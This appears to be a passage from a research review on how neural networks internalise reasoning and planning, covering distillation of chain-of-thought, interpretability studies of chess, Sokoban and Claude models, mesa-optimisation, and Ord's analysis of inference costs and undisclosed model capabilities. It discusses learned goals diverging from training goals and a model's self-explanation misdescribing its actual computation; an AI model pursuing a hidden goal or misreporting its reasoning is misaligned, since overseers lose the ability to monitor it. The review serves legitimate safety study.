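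Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with several layers, where the written reasoning forms a tree. With eight hidden places, the reasoning first gives the parity of each of four pairs, then combines these into two results and finally into one, for a total of seven results on three levels. They remove a whole level at a time, so training takes three stages instead of seven. With 1,024 hidden places, it takes ten stages instead of 1,023. Each stage trains one more layer to compute one more level of the tree. A single gradient update per stage is enough, and the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the input's length.

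In this second proof, unlike in the counter experiments, the steps do end up in successive layers, but the designers arranged much of this themselves. They restricted which positions each position can attend to, so that every level of the tree has access only to the levels below it, and added gates that keep the layers from interfering with one another's results. They also left blank positions where the deleted results had been, which gives the network room to work them out in parallel. Together, the two proofs show that a network can absorb written steps either within a layer or from layer to layer, but not which of these an ordinary language model would do.

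Both proofs also depend on somebody supplying written steps that reveal the hidden places one by one, so whoever writes them already knows the answer. Internalisation can therefore turn a known slow method into a fast one that direct training would never have found, but it can't find the slow method. In Christiano's scheme, amplification does that, and if the team can't solve a problem, the student has nothing to learn from.

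### Shorter reasoning in full-size models

For larger models and harder problems, much recent work aims to shorten the reasoning instead of removing it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-step method called BIRD. They first ask a model to solve problems briefly, keep the brief solutions that reach the right answer, and train the model to write them without being asked. Then they use on-policy distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the model that has been told to be brief. An earlier method, CRISP, uses only the second step. It is weak when the student is long-winded, because the teacher predicts each next token from the student's own attempt, and even good predictions do little to shorten an attempt that is already long-winded.

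The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, followed by the average number of tokens per answer.

| Model | Original | Asked to be brief | CRISP | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2%, 3,099 | 89.2%, 2,045 | 89.6%, 2,102 | 92.0%, 1,115 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.6%, 2,767 | 85.4%, 1,853 | 82.2%, 1,601 | 85.4%, 1,034 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.4%, 2,673 | 82.0%, 1,949 | 81.4%, 1,515 | 79.6%, 1,092 |

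BIRD cut the largest model's token use by 64%, and accuracy rose by 5.8 points. It cut the smallest model's token use by 59%. That model scored about the same as before, but 2.4 points lower than when it was just asked to be brief. The 2.4-point gap is 12 problems out of 500, with one attempt at each, so it may be partly chance.

Shorter reasoning probably helps because it lets the model finish more of its answers. Dong and colleagues cut every answer off at 8,192 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit usually hasn't given an answer yet. Avoiding the cutoff would raise the score even if the reasoning became slightly worse. The effect should be largest on hard problems, and it seems to be. On the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen3-8B scored 38.3% and the BIRD version 58.3%. The original model scored higher than either figure in Yin and colleagues' tests, where its thinking mode had room for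 much longer answers. Those tests used a different set of competition problems, but the comparison suggests that the limit had lowered the original model's score. Dong and colleagues also picked the best saved version of each trained model separately for each test, which favours BIRD and CRISP over the untrained models.

Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, claims to have gone further and made the reasoning disappear from the output. The task is to answer questions about documents that can run to hundreds of pages. Veselka trained two models, Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion weights and Qwen3 VL with 32 billion, to begin by writing out the evidence from the most relevant pages. Most training examples had a special token in the prompt that called for this reasoning. The final model is a blend of the original weights and the trained ones,

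θ = θ_original + α (θ_trained − θ_original).

With α at 0.5, the Mistral model reasoned in writing on 77% of questions and used an average of 1,637 tokens per answer. With α at 0.25, it stopped writing its reasoning, though nobody had trained it to, and used 132 tokens, about a twelfth as many. Its score on the main document tests was comparable. The Qwen model, blended in the same way, scored 58.3% on the main test, 2.9 points more than before training and slightly more than a model with seven times as many weights.

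Some of this gain could come just from training on good answers. To test that, Veselka removed the special token from the prompt. The score fell by 3.8 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Mistral, although neither model had been writing any reasoning. Veselka concludes that the token triggers a compressed form of the page-by-page search inside the network. The result does show that the token changes how the model arrives at its answers. But only 5% of the training examples lacked the token, so the model was less used to working without it, and that alone might have lowered the score by a few points.

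## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Veselka inferred a hidden search from a model's scores, but a network can earn good scores without searching. Suppose a chess network moves its knight to a square where it attacks the king and queen at once. The network may have computed that the king must move and that the knight can then take the queen. Or it may have learned only that knights placed like this usually win something, without representing any later move. A rule of thumb like this, based on how the present position looks, is called a heuristic. Both methods give the same move here, but they give different moves in a less common position, such as one where a distant bishop can capture the knight.

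A network that has learned to match a search's moves might therefore contain a search, a large stock of heuristics, or some of each. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates where they lead and selects the best, so a network can have a plan without having compared it with any others.

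### Reading and changing activations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers use three main methods to test whether these activations represent a plan.

A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because a probe might compute the answer itself, researchers also train probes on the activations of an untrained network or on the raw board for comparison.

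In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs and copy the activations at one place from one run into the other. In steering, they push the activations towards a different plan and watch whether the behaviour follows. If h is the list of activations and p the list of probe weights, the probe's score is p·h, and the smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level α is

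h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

For example, if h is (3, 1) and p is (1, 2), the score is 5. Raising it to 10 changes h to (4, 3).

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Activation patching | The output depends on something stored at that place | What is stored there, and whether it matters for other inputs |
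| Steering | Changing the represented plan changes the behaviour as predicted | Whether the network works this way undisturbed, since a strong push can produce activations that never normally occur |

### Looking ahead in chess

The developers of Leela Chess Zero trained its network on the results of searches by an earlier model, so studying the network is a direct test of what remains of search after imitation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network with the external search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

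"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square where White's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the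 square of the first move or the changed square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

One part of the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. This link is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind, and setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the square of White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

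This is good causal evidence that the network looks ahead to Black's reply and White's next move. It does not show search, because Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences, though the extent of this depends strongly on the position.

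The puzzles favour look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose hard positions that had one winning line and that Leela had solved. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, often because Black captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in puzzles without this pattern, so some of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

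A network can also look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to see whether look-ahead fails there or works and is overruled. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead, which suggests that heuristics and look-ahead both influence the move and can conflict. This could also explain why the searchless chess transformer plays so well yet makes tactical mistakes, but nobody has shown that it does.

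### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Unlike Leela, agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban had no search to imitate and learned only from rewards. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one pushed into a corner is stuck, and a careless early move can make the level impossible to solve.

The agents use a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move, so it does nine layers of computation in sequence per move. The network also carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can keep improving a plan over several moves, which a single forward pass can't do.

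In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets, and these routes grew from both ends. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

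To test whether the agent acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. Without steering, the agent took the short path. They then steered its activations to mark the short path as unused and to point towards the long one. Steering the last layer made the agent walk the long path in 98.8% of trials and push a box along it in 80.6%. Steering in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

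The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which an obvious route turns out to be blocked and a longer one replaces it. This looks like evaluation, but they chose the examples by eye.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network, with 1.29 million weights, and tested it in 2024 on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Steering changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that the box could be steered in any of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. A probe for the agent's own movements predicted them fairly well, but steering with it worked only 7.1% of the time, so a plan that a probe can read does not always drive behaviour.

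Training on reward also taught the agent to gain extra inference compute by walking in circles. It sometimes did this near the start of a level, without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these detours than at comparable moments. When they made it wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared and it solved 4.7% more levels.

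They could not find a value attached to each plan, or any link between the agent's thinking time and how much work a standard search program needed for the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

A later study revised that picture by examining the weights themselves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found groups of activations that each stand for pushing a box, or moving the agent, in one direction from a given square. The network builds a plan from them as follows:

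1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

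In one test level, a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. The network's activations represented both routes at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger representation had eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the representations suppress each other, both stayed active. This is causal evidence of a choice between alternatives, but the network compares the strength of two sets of activations, which does not necessarily measure how good the routes are.

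The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, but it also used its route-building to solve a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The counters that had internalised their steps failed on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests they had learned a less general method than the agent's.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme before it starts the second line, or only when it reaches the end of that line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates which happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by decomposing its activations into features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts such as a word or a sound.

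When the first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model end the line with "habit" instead and also changed words in the middle of the line. The researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. In one, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in place of a line about a peaceful night.

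Steering in the first couplet worked only at the line break, which makes it hard to explain the result as a general push towards certain words. The plan reached one line ahead, about seven words. Two candidate words were active together, but nothing shows that the model worked out a line for each and chose the better one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model plans only sometimes or their method misses some plans.

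Other models may hold the same information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Using probes alone could have led them to report planning in every family.

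### Unwritten steps in language models

A model can also use hidden computation to work out an intermediate fact, which is simpler than planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the state to find the capital, although they found that a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

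Such shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on hidden reasoning, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts were removed. In other cases, a model recalls the intermediate fact but fails to use it for the next step.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for hidden steps that a model could put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by its J, then applying the model's usual conversion from its final layer into words, gives a list of words that those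 activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one particular text.

They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list contained "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither appeared in the model's output. In this small calculation, an ordinary language model seems to have carried out successive steps in successive layers, as in the proof by Huang and colleagues.

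The arithmetic example shows only what the method could read. To test for causation, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item and then name it, and replaced the chosen item's direction in the activations with another item's. One swap changed the model's answer from soccer to rugby. Across many categories, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also divided each concept's representation into a part made up of such word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

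When the researchers suppressed the word-like part of the activations more broadly, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the model uses these representations to reason as well as to report. But it is not evidence of search. In the arithmetic task, the instruction supplied both steps, so the model had no alternatives to compare.

Other hidden calculations look much more like heuristics. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92, separately finds that it must end in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. If written reasoning can misdescribe even a simple sum, that matters to anyone who relies on it to monitor a model.

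### Could the search have its own goal?

Training searches through possible weights for a network that scores well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the resulting network might also search, choosing among plans by a measure of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its measure the mesa-objective. They worried that the mesa-objective could differ from the goal of training.

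Suppose that in every Sokoban training level the targets are pink and nothing else is. One agent plans to push boxes onto targets and another plans to push them onto pink squares, and training rewards both equally. In a new level with a pink patch of floor, the second agent would push boxes there. This is more serious than a blind spot because the planning skill that makes the network useful would also make it more reliable at pursuing the wrong goal. Hubinger raised this inner alignment problem about the student in Christiano's scheme.

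Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that their Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser. It plans internally, and they interpret the strength of a route's activations as a learned estimate of its value. Unlike the training reward, this estimate doesn't include a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The agent still prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and so get established first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

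The claim goes further than the evidence for planning. The paper acknowledges that the activations differ from an ordinary value estimate and that built-in biases help decide between routes, so it is unclear whether the agent ranks plans by a goal or follows a procedure that usually gets boxes onto targets. The mismatch it reports is also harmless, since the agent still tries to solve the level. None of the studies separated two goals that had coincided in training, as the pink squares would, and then checked which one the plans followed. In Leela, researchers have found representations of future moves but not of a goal, and the planned rhyme served only the line being written.

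The worry also assumes that the network has a goal. It might instead be a bundle of heuristics, each learned because it helped in some situations, with no single measure that ranks every outcome. The two-part addition and the overruled look-ahead in Leela both fit this description. In unfamiliar conditions the heuristics could conflict, and the network would then be more likely to behave incoherently than to pursue a wrong goal skillfully.

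The reply weakens the inference from capable behaviour to a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that a network is safe. Explaining KataGo's losses to the ring attacks doesn't require any goal besides winning. A network made of simple rules can also behave coherently. The Sokoban agent plans with local rules, such as extending a route by one square or suppressing the weaker of two routes. Together, these rules direct boxes to targets even on boards much larger than those used in training. The questions for mesa-optimisation are whether the rules keep steering towards the same result when circumstances change, and whether the developers wanted that result.

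## Costs and silent abilities of deployed models

A company that serves a reasoning model pays for every token the model writes. If the model could reach the same answers without writing out its reasoning, the company would avoid most of that expense. So companies have a commercial reason to run the loop of amplification and distillation, whatever they think of Christiano's hopes for safety. They don't publish enough about their training to show whether they run it, but outsiders can study prices, the length of answers, and how well models do when they have to answer immediately.

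### Turning inference into lasting ability

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, described how the loop might work for language models in a February 2025 Forethought essay, the same one in which he put AlphaGo Zero's network at the level of a human professional. Press reports at the time suggested that companies were gaining little from making models much larger than GPT-4 for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. OpenAI had also shown that its o1 model scored higher on a mathematics test the longer it reasoned. Ord asked what would happen if companies put most of their additional computation into inference.

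Drawing partly on Jones's experiments with Hex, he estimated that ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. His rule of thumb counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

A model that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute would then perform like one with about 630 times as much pre-training, unless its performance plateaued first. But the company would have to pay for the extra inference on every question.

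Developers could instead use the inference compute during training. For example, they could have a reasoning model write many proofs, programs and essays, then add the best of them to the next model's pre-training data. Ord thinks this would mainly allow pre-training to keep growing after good human writing ran short.

Repeating amplification and distillation could improve a model more than a single round does. Ord's example starts with GPT-4o as M[0] and amplifies it by letting it reason at length, as o1 does. The distilled model, M[1], then learns to give the final answers without the reasoning. If this works, M[1] is more capable than GPT-4o at the same cost per answer, and the next round starts from M[1].

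Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, which by his count went through about 1,160 rounds, as evidence that such a loop can keep improving a system for a long time. Each round for a language model might take much less time than a new pre-training run, so progress could be fast. He thinks this is arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems raise their own abilities, and that it is broader than in Go because a language model could improve its general intelligence.

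Ord says it is "not at all clear" that the loop would work. Improvement might level off quickly, as it did in several of the self-distillation experiments. Each new student might need many more weights than the last. A round might take too long, the loop might need too many rounds, or the engineering might take years.

The step where M[1] drops the reasoning has the least support. System 2 distillation failed at this step on school mathematics. Yin and colleagues' larger model improved over repeated rounds, but it did so by writing much longer answers, whereas Ord's loop requires each student to write less.

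### Stronger models that nobody outside has seen

Ord first considers what would happen if companies used the extra inference only to answer customers. Some of the effects would slow the spread of new models. With 100 times as much inference per answer, a company could run only 1% as many copies of a new model on the same chips. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than those people, which would leave time to study the systems. Anyone who stole a model's weights would still have to pay for the inference.

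Successful distillation would undo most of this. A model that answers well without long reasoning is cheap to run, so a company could deploy a very large number of copies as soon as training ended. The weights would also be worth more to a thief, because they would contain the ability that previously required extra inference.

Ord's main concern about the loop is that people outside the company might not know how far it had gone. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation inside the loop counts towards that total, but Ord points out that the threshold brings oversight only once a company puts the model on the market. Before then, the company could run many rounds in private. Politicians and the public would not have tried the strongest models, so they would be less prepared to regulate them and more shocked by their eventual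 release.

The loop might also bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Outsiders could not tell whether this was happening, so they would not know whether emergency measures were needed. Ord concludes that it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

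Ord revised the essay eight months later for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. The new version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), keeps the argument but makes several claims more cautiously. Ord had first warned that inference scaling could break regulation based on training compute. He now thinks the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training, so he argues only that inference scaling complicates such regulation. He adds that someone who stole a model and cared about only a few tasks, such as finding information for a biological weapon, could afford long reasoning on those.

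Ord writes that nobody has yet seen a laboratory successfully use the loop of amplification and distillation on language models, and that this "should give pause regarding its usefulness". In a footnote, he suggests that the loop might work in fields like mathematics and coding but not in others, which would produce superhuman ability in only a few areas. The experiments with answer checkers make this outcome more plausible than superhuman ability in every area. He also sees the lack of visibility as a reason to consider regulating companies as a whole instead of individual models.

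The case for disclosure doesn't depend on whether the loop works. A company can keep any strong model to itself, regardless of how the model was trained, and outsiders will be equally uninformed. The prediction of shorter timelines is weaker because it assumes the loop works.

### When distillation pays for itself

Both versions of Ord's paper include a formula for the computation that a model uses over its lifetime:

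total ≈ ND + post-training + dNI.

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in pre-training, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. Post-training covers later training stages, such as reinforcement learning. One unit of computation is the work of using one weight for one token.

For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes 10²⁵ units of compute and each answer takes 10¹⁵, so after ten billion questions the answers have used as much compute as pre-training. He says commercial frontier models apparently tend to pass this point.

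For a heavily used model, it is cheaper to put ability into the weights than into longer answers. Using ten times as much inference per answer raises the total cost almost tenfold, while ten times as much pre-training raises it only about threefold. This is because developers usually split the extra pre-training between more weights and more data, and only the added weights make answers more expensive. For a model that will answer a single question, a longer answer is cheaper, because the model could write trillions of tokens before the cost of the answer approached the cost of training.

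The formula also gives an estimate of when distillation pays off. Suppose a model with 10¹² weights writes 10,000 tokens per answer, and distillation could reduce this to 1,000. Each question would then save

10¹² × (10,000 − 1,000) = 9 × 10¹⁵ units.

The developers first generate 100 million long answers, which takes 10²⁴ units of computation, and then train the student on a short form of each. Ord's formula counts training and generation equally, but training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. Training adds 3 × 10²³ units, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴. The developers save that much computation after about 140 million questions.

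The number of weights cancels out. If long answers have L tokens and short ones S, the number of questions needed for each training example is

(L + 3S) / (L − S),

which is 1.44 here. The table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of distillation | Saving per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 140 million |
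| Developers have to redo one short answer in five at full length | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 190 million |
| Distillation only halves the length of answers | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 500 million |
| Only one long answer in ten is good enough to train on | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 billion |

Even the last figure is far below ten billion questions. At that volume, the original example would save about 70 times what it cost.

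Two of the possible failures Ord describes would increase the compute needed. If the student needed ten times as many weights to give the short answer, each token would take ten times as much compute, and the shorter answer would save nothing. If the loop needed as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero's, at the same compute per round, it would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ units, about 50 times the compute used in pre-training when training tokens count triple. Ten rounds would take less than half as much compute as pre-training.

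The example assumes that the short answers are as accurate as the long ones. Accuracy can fall a lot, as it did when Mistral 7B had to solve school mathematics problems without written reasoning. The second row of the table assumes that somebody notices each failure and runs the question again. Customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong, and then they bear the consequences, which the formula doesn't include.

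### Does long reasoning stay expensive?

In later work, Ord argued that companies would struggle to avoid the cost of long reasoning. In two charts OpenAI published for o1, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take two such increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much. Ord also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so even the gain from reinforcement learning makes each use of the model more expensive.

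In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI replied with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which accepts an important part of the argument. It agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning does not particularly seem to fit more steps into each forward pass. If so, reinforcement learning has made models much better at reasoning, but not by making the reasoning silent.

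Epoch AI disagrees about how long the expense lasts, and roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months. At the faster estimated rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

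Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the estimate relies on a few data points, and methods have probably improved since. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from extra computation as a standard one.

The two positions are largely compatible. Ord describes the most capable models at release, and Epoch AI describes what the same ability costs later. A company could face high inference costs on its newest model every year while last year's abilities became cheap.

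A related dispute is whether recent progress has come from spending more on each task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a week's work naturally takes more tokens than an hour's, so it counts higher spending as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a person would charge. A second Redwood Research post finds no such rise across successive frontier models, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

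This is evidence that progress hasn't come only from longer reasoning. Models have also become better at using a given amount of computation. A successful loop would have this effect, but so would better pre-training or more efficient written reasoning, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### What companies distil

The best-documented commercial use of distillation keeps the written reasoning, as DeepSeek did when it trained small models on R1's solutions. Epoch AI describes this approach as a prominent way to make models cheaper.

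Companies also train models to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. This is closer to internalisation, though a model can save many tokens by repeating itself less, without doing more of its reasoning silently.

Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. That would be at least one round of amplification followed by distillation. But o3 still reasons at length, and in one demonstration it used 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. If the reports are right, OpenAI used the loop to improve the model's written reasoning rather than remove it.

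Epoch AI says that models heavily distilled from larger ones seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score may overstate how much cheaper the same ability has become in ordinary use. It also suspects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities, however their developers train them.

### What falling prices show

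Several studies have measured how fast AI is becoming cheaper, and their results differ widely because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores to estimate how the price of a token changes when capability stays the same.

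| Study | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 times (40%) |

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, for about 30 cents a question. By the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for 0.04 cents a question (Epoch AI report, quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

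Much of such a fall may be unrelated to the weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that the cost of a new ability falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates amount to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The report offers one explanation, that a company can charge extra while it alone offers the ability and loses that premium when competitors catch up. Developers may also have tuned their models to well-known tests.

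*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown of the fall in prices. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.3 a year and, for models with published weights, better algorithms account for about 3 (3.2 on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8). The algorithmic factor would include any internalisation, along with smaller models, better training data and more efficient software for running models.

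Zhu finds a much slower and less regular fall in price for a given level of capability. Average list prices rose slightly, and the whole improvement came from companies selling more capable models at similar prices. Half of the improvement came in two months of 2025, when companies released several new models, and there was none between January and July 2026. The estimate also depends on how one measures capability, and reasonable alternatives give a fall of 29% to 59% a year.

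The price per token can't show whether a model has internalised search. If a model learns to answer in 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the customer pays a tenth as much while the price per token stays the same. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026. The results were too uncertain to show whether this price rose or fell. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

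The cost of a whole answer reflects its length and all the other causes combined. The table shows the expected effect of each cause alone.

| Cause | Price per token | Tokens per answer | Have the weights absorbed written steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips or software | Falls | Unchanged | No |
| More competition between sellers | Falls | Unchanged | No |
| A smaller model imitates a larger one's reasoning | Falls | Roughly unchanged | No |
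| The model repeats itself less | Unchanged | Falls | No |
| The model does some of the steps silently | Unchanged | Falls | Yes |

The last two rows look the same to an outside observer. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine while the price per token roughly tripled, which fits either row combined with a more expensive model.

On some tasks, answers are getting longer. *Razavi-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about analogue circuits and compares the cost of fully correct answers from before 2026 with the cost since July 2026. The median fell from 5.2 to 3.9 cents because cheaper models could now answer correctly. But the cost of a correct answer to any given question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon,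 at the same price per token.

This is one narrow subject, but it is a natural place to look for savings if companies could reliably make models reason without writing out the steps. Older models could already answer these questions by reasoning in writing, so that reasoning could have been distilled, but recent models still wrote more than older ones.

### Answering at once

A more direct approach is to forbid written reasoning and see how hard a problem the model can still solve. Epoch AI reports in a footnote, without giving figures there, that the ability to reason within a single forward pass appears to be growing exponentially. If the trend is real, tasks that once needed a long chain of thought could need far fewer tokens.

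Ord's loop should produce growth of this kind, but Epoch AI does not think that reinforcement learning is driving it, and suggests that it may require larger models. A larger model usually has more layers, and so more stages of calculation before it answers, and has usually learned more during pre-training. Either difference could improve immediate answers without anyone distilling a chain of thought. A larger model would also need more compute for each forward pass, which would work against the savings from smaller models.

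Such tests are easy to get wrong. A model can still reason in its answer when its thinking mode is off, as Qwen3-8B did in Yin and colleagues' tests, so it has to give only the final answer. The problems also have to be new, since the model may remember the answers to familiar ones. Even then, an answer of several tokens allows several forward passes.

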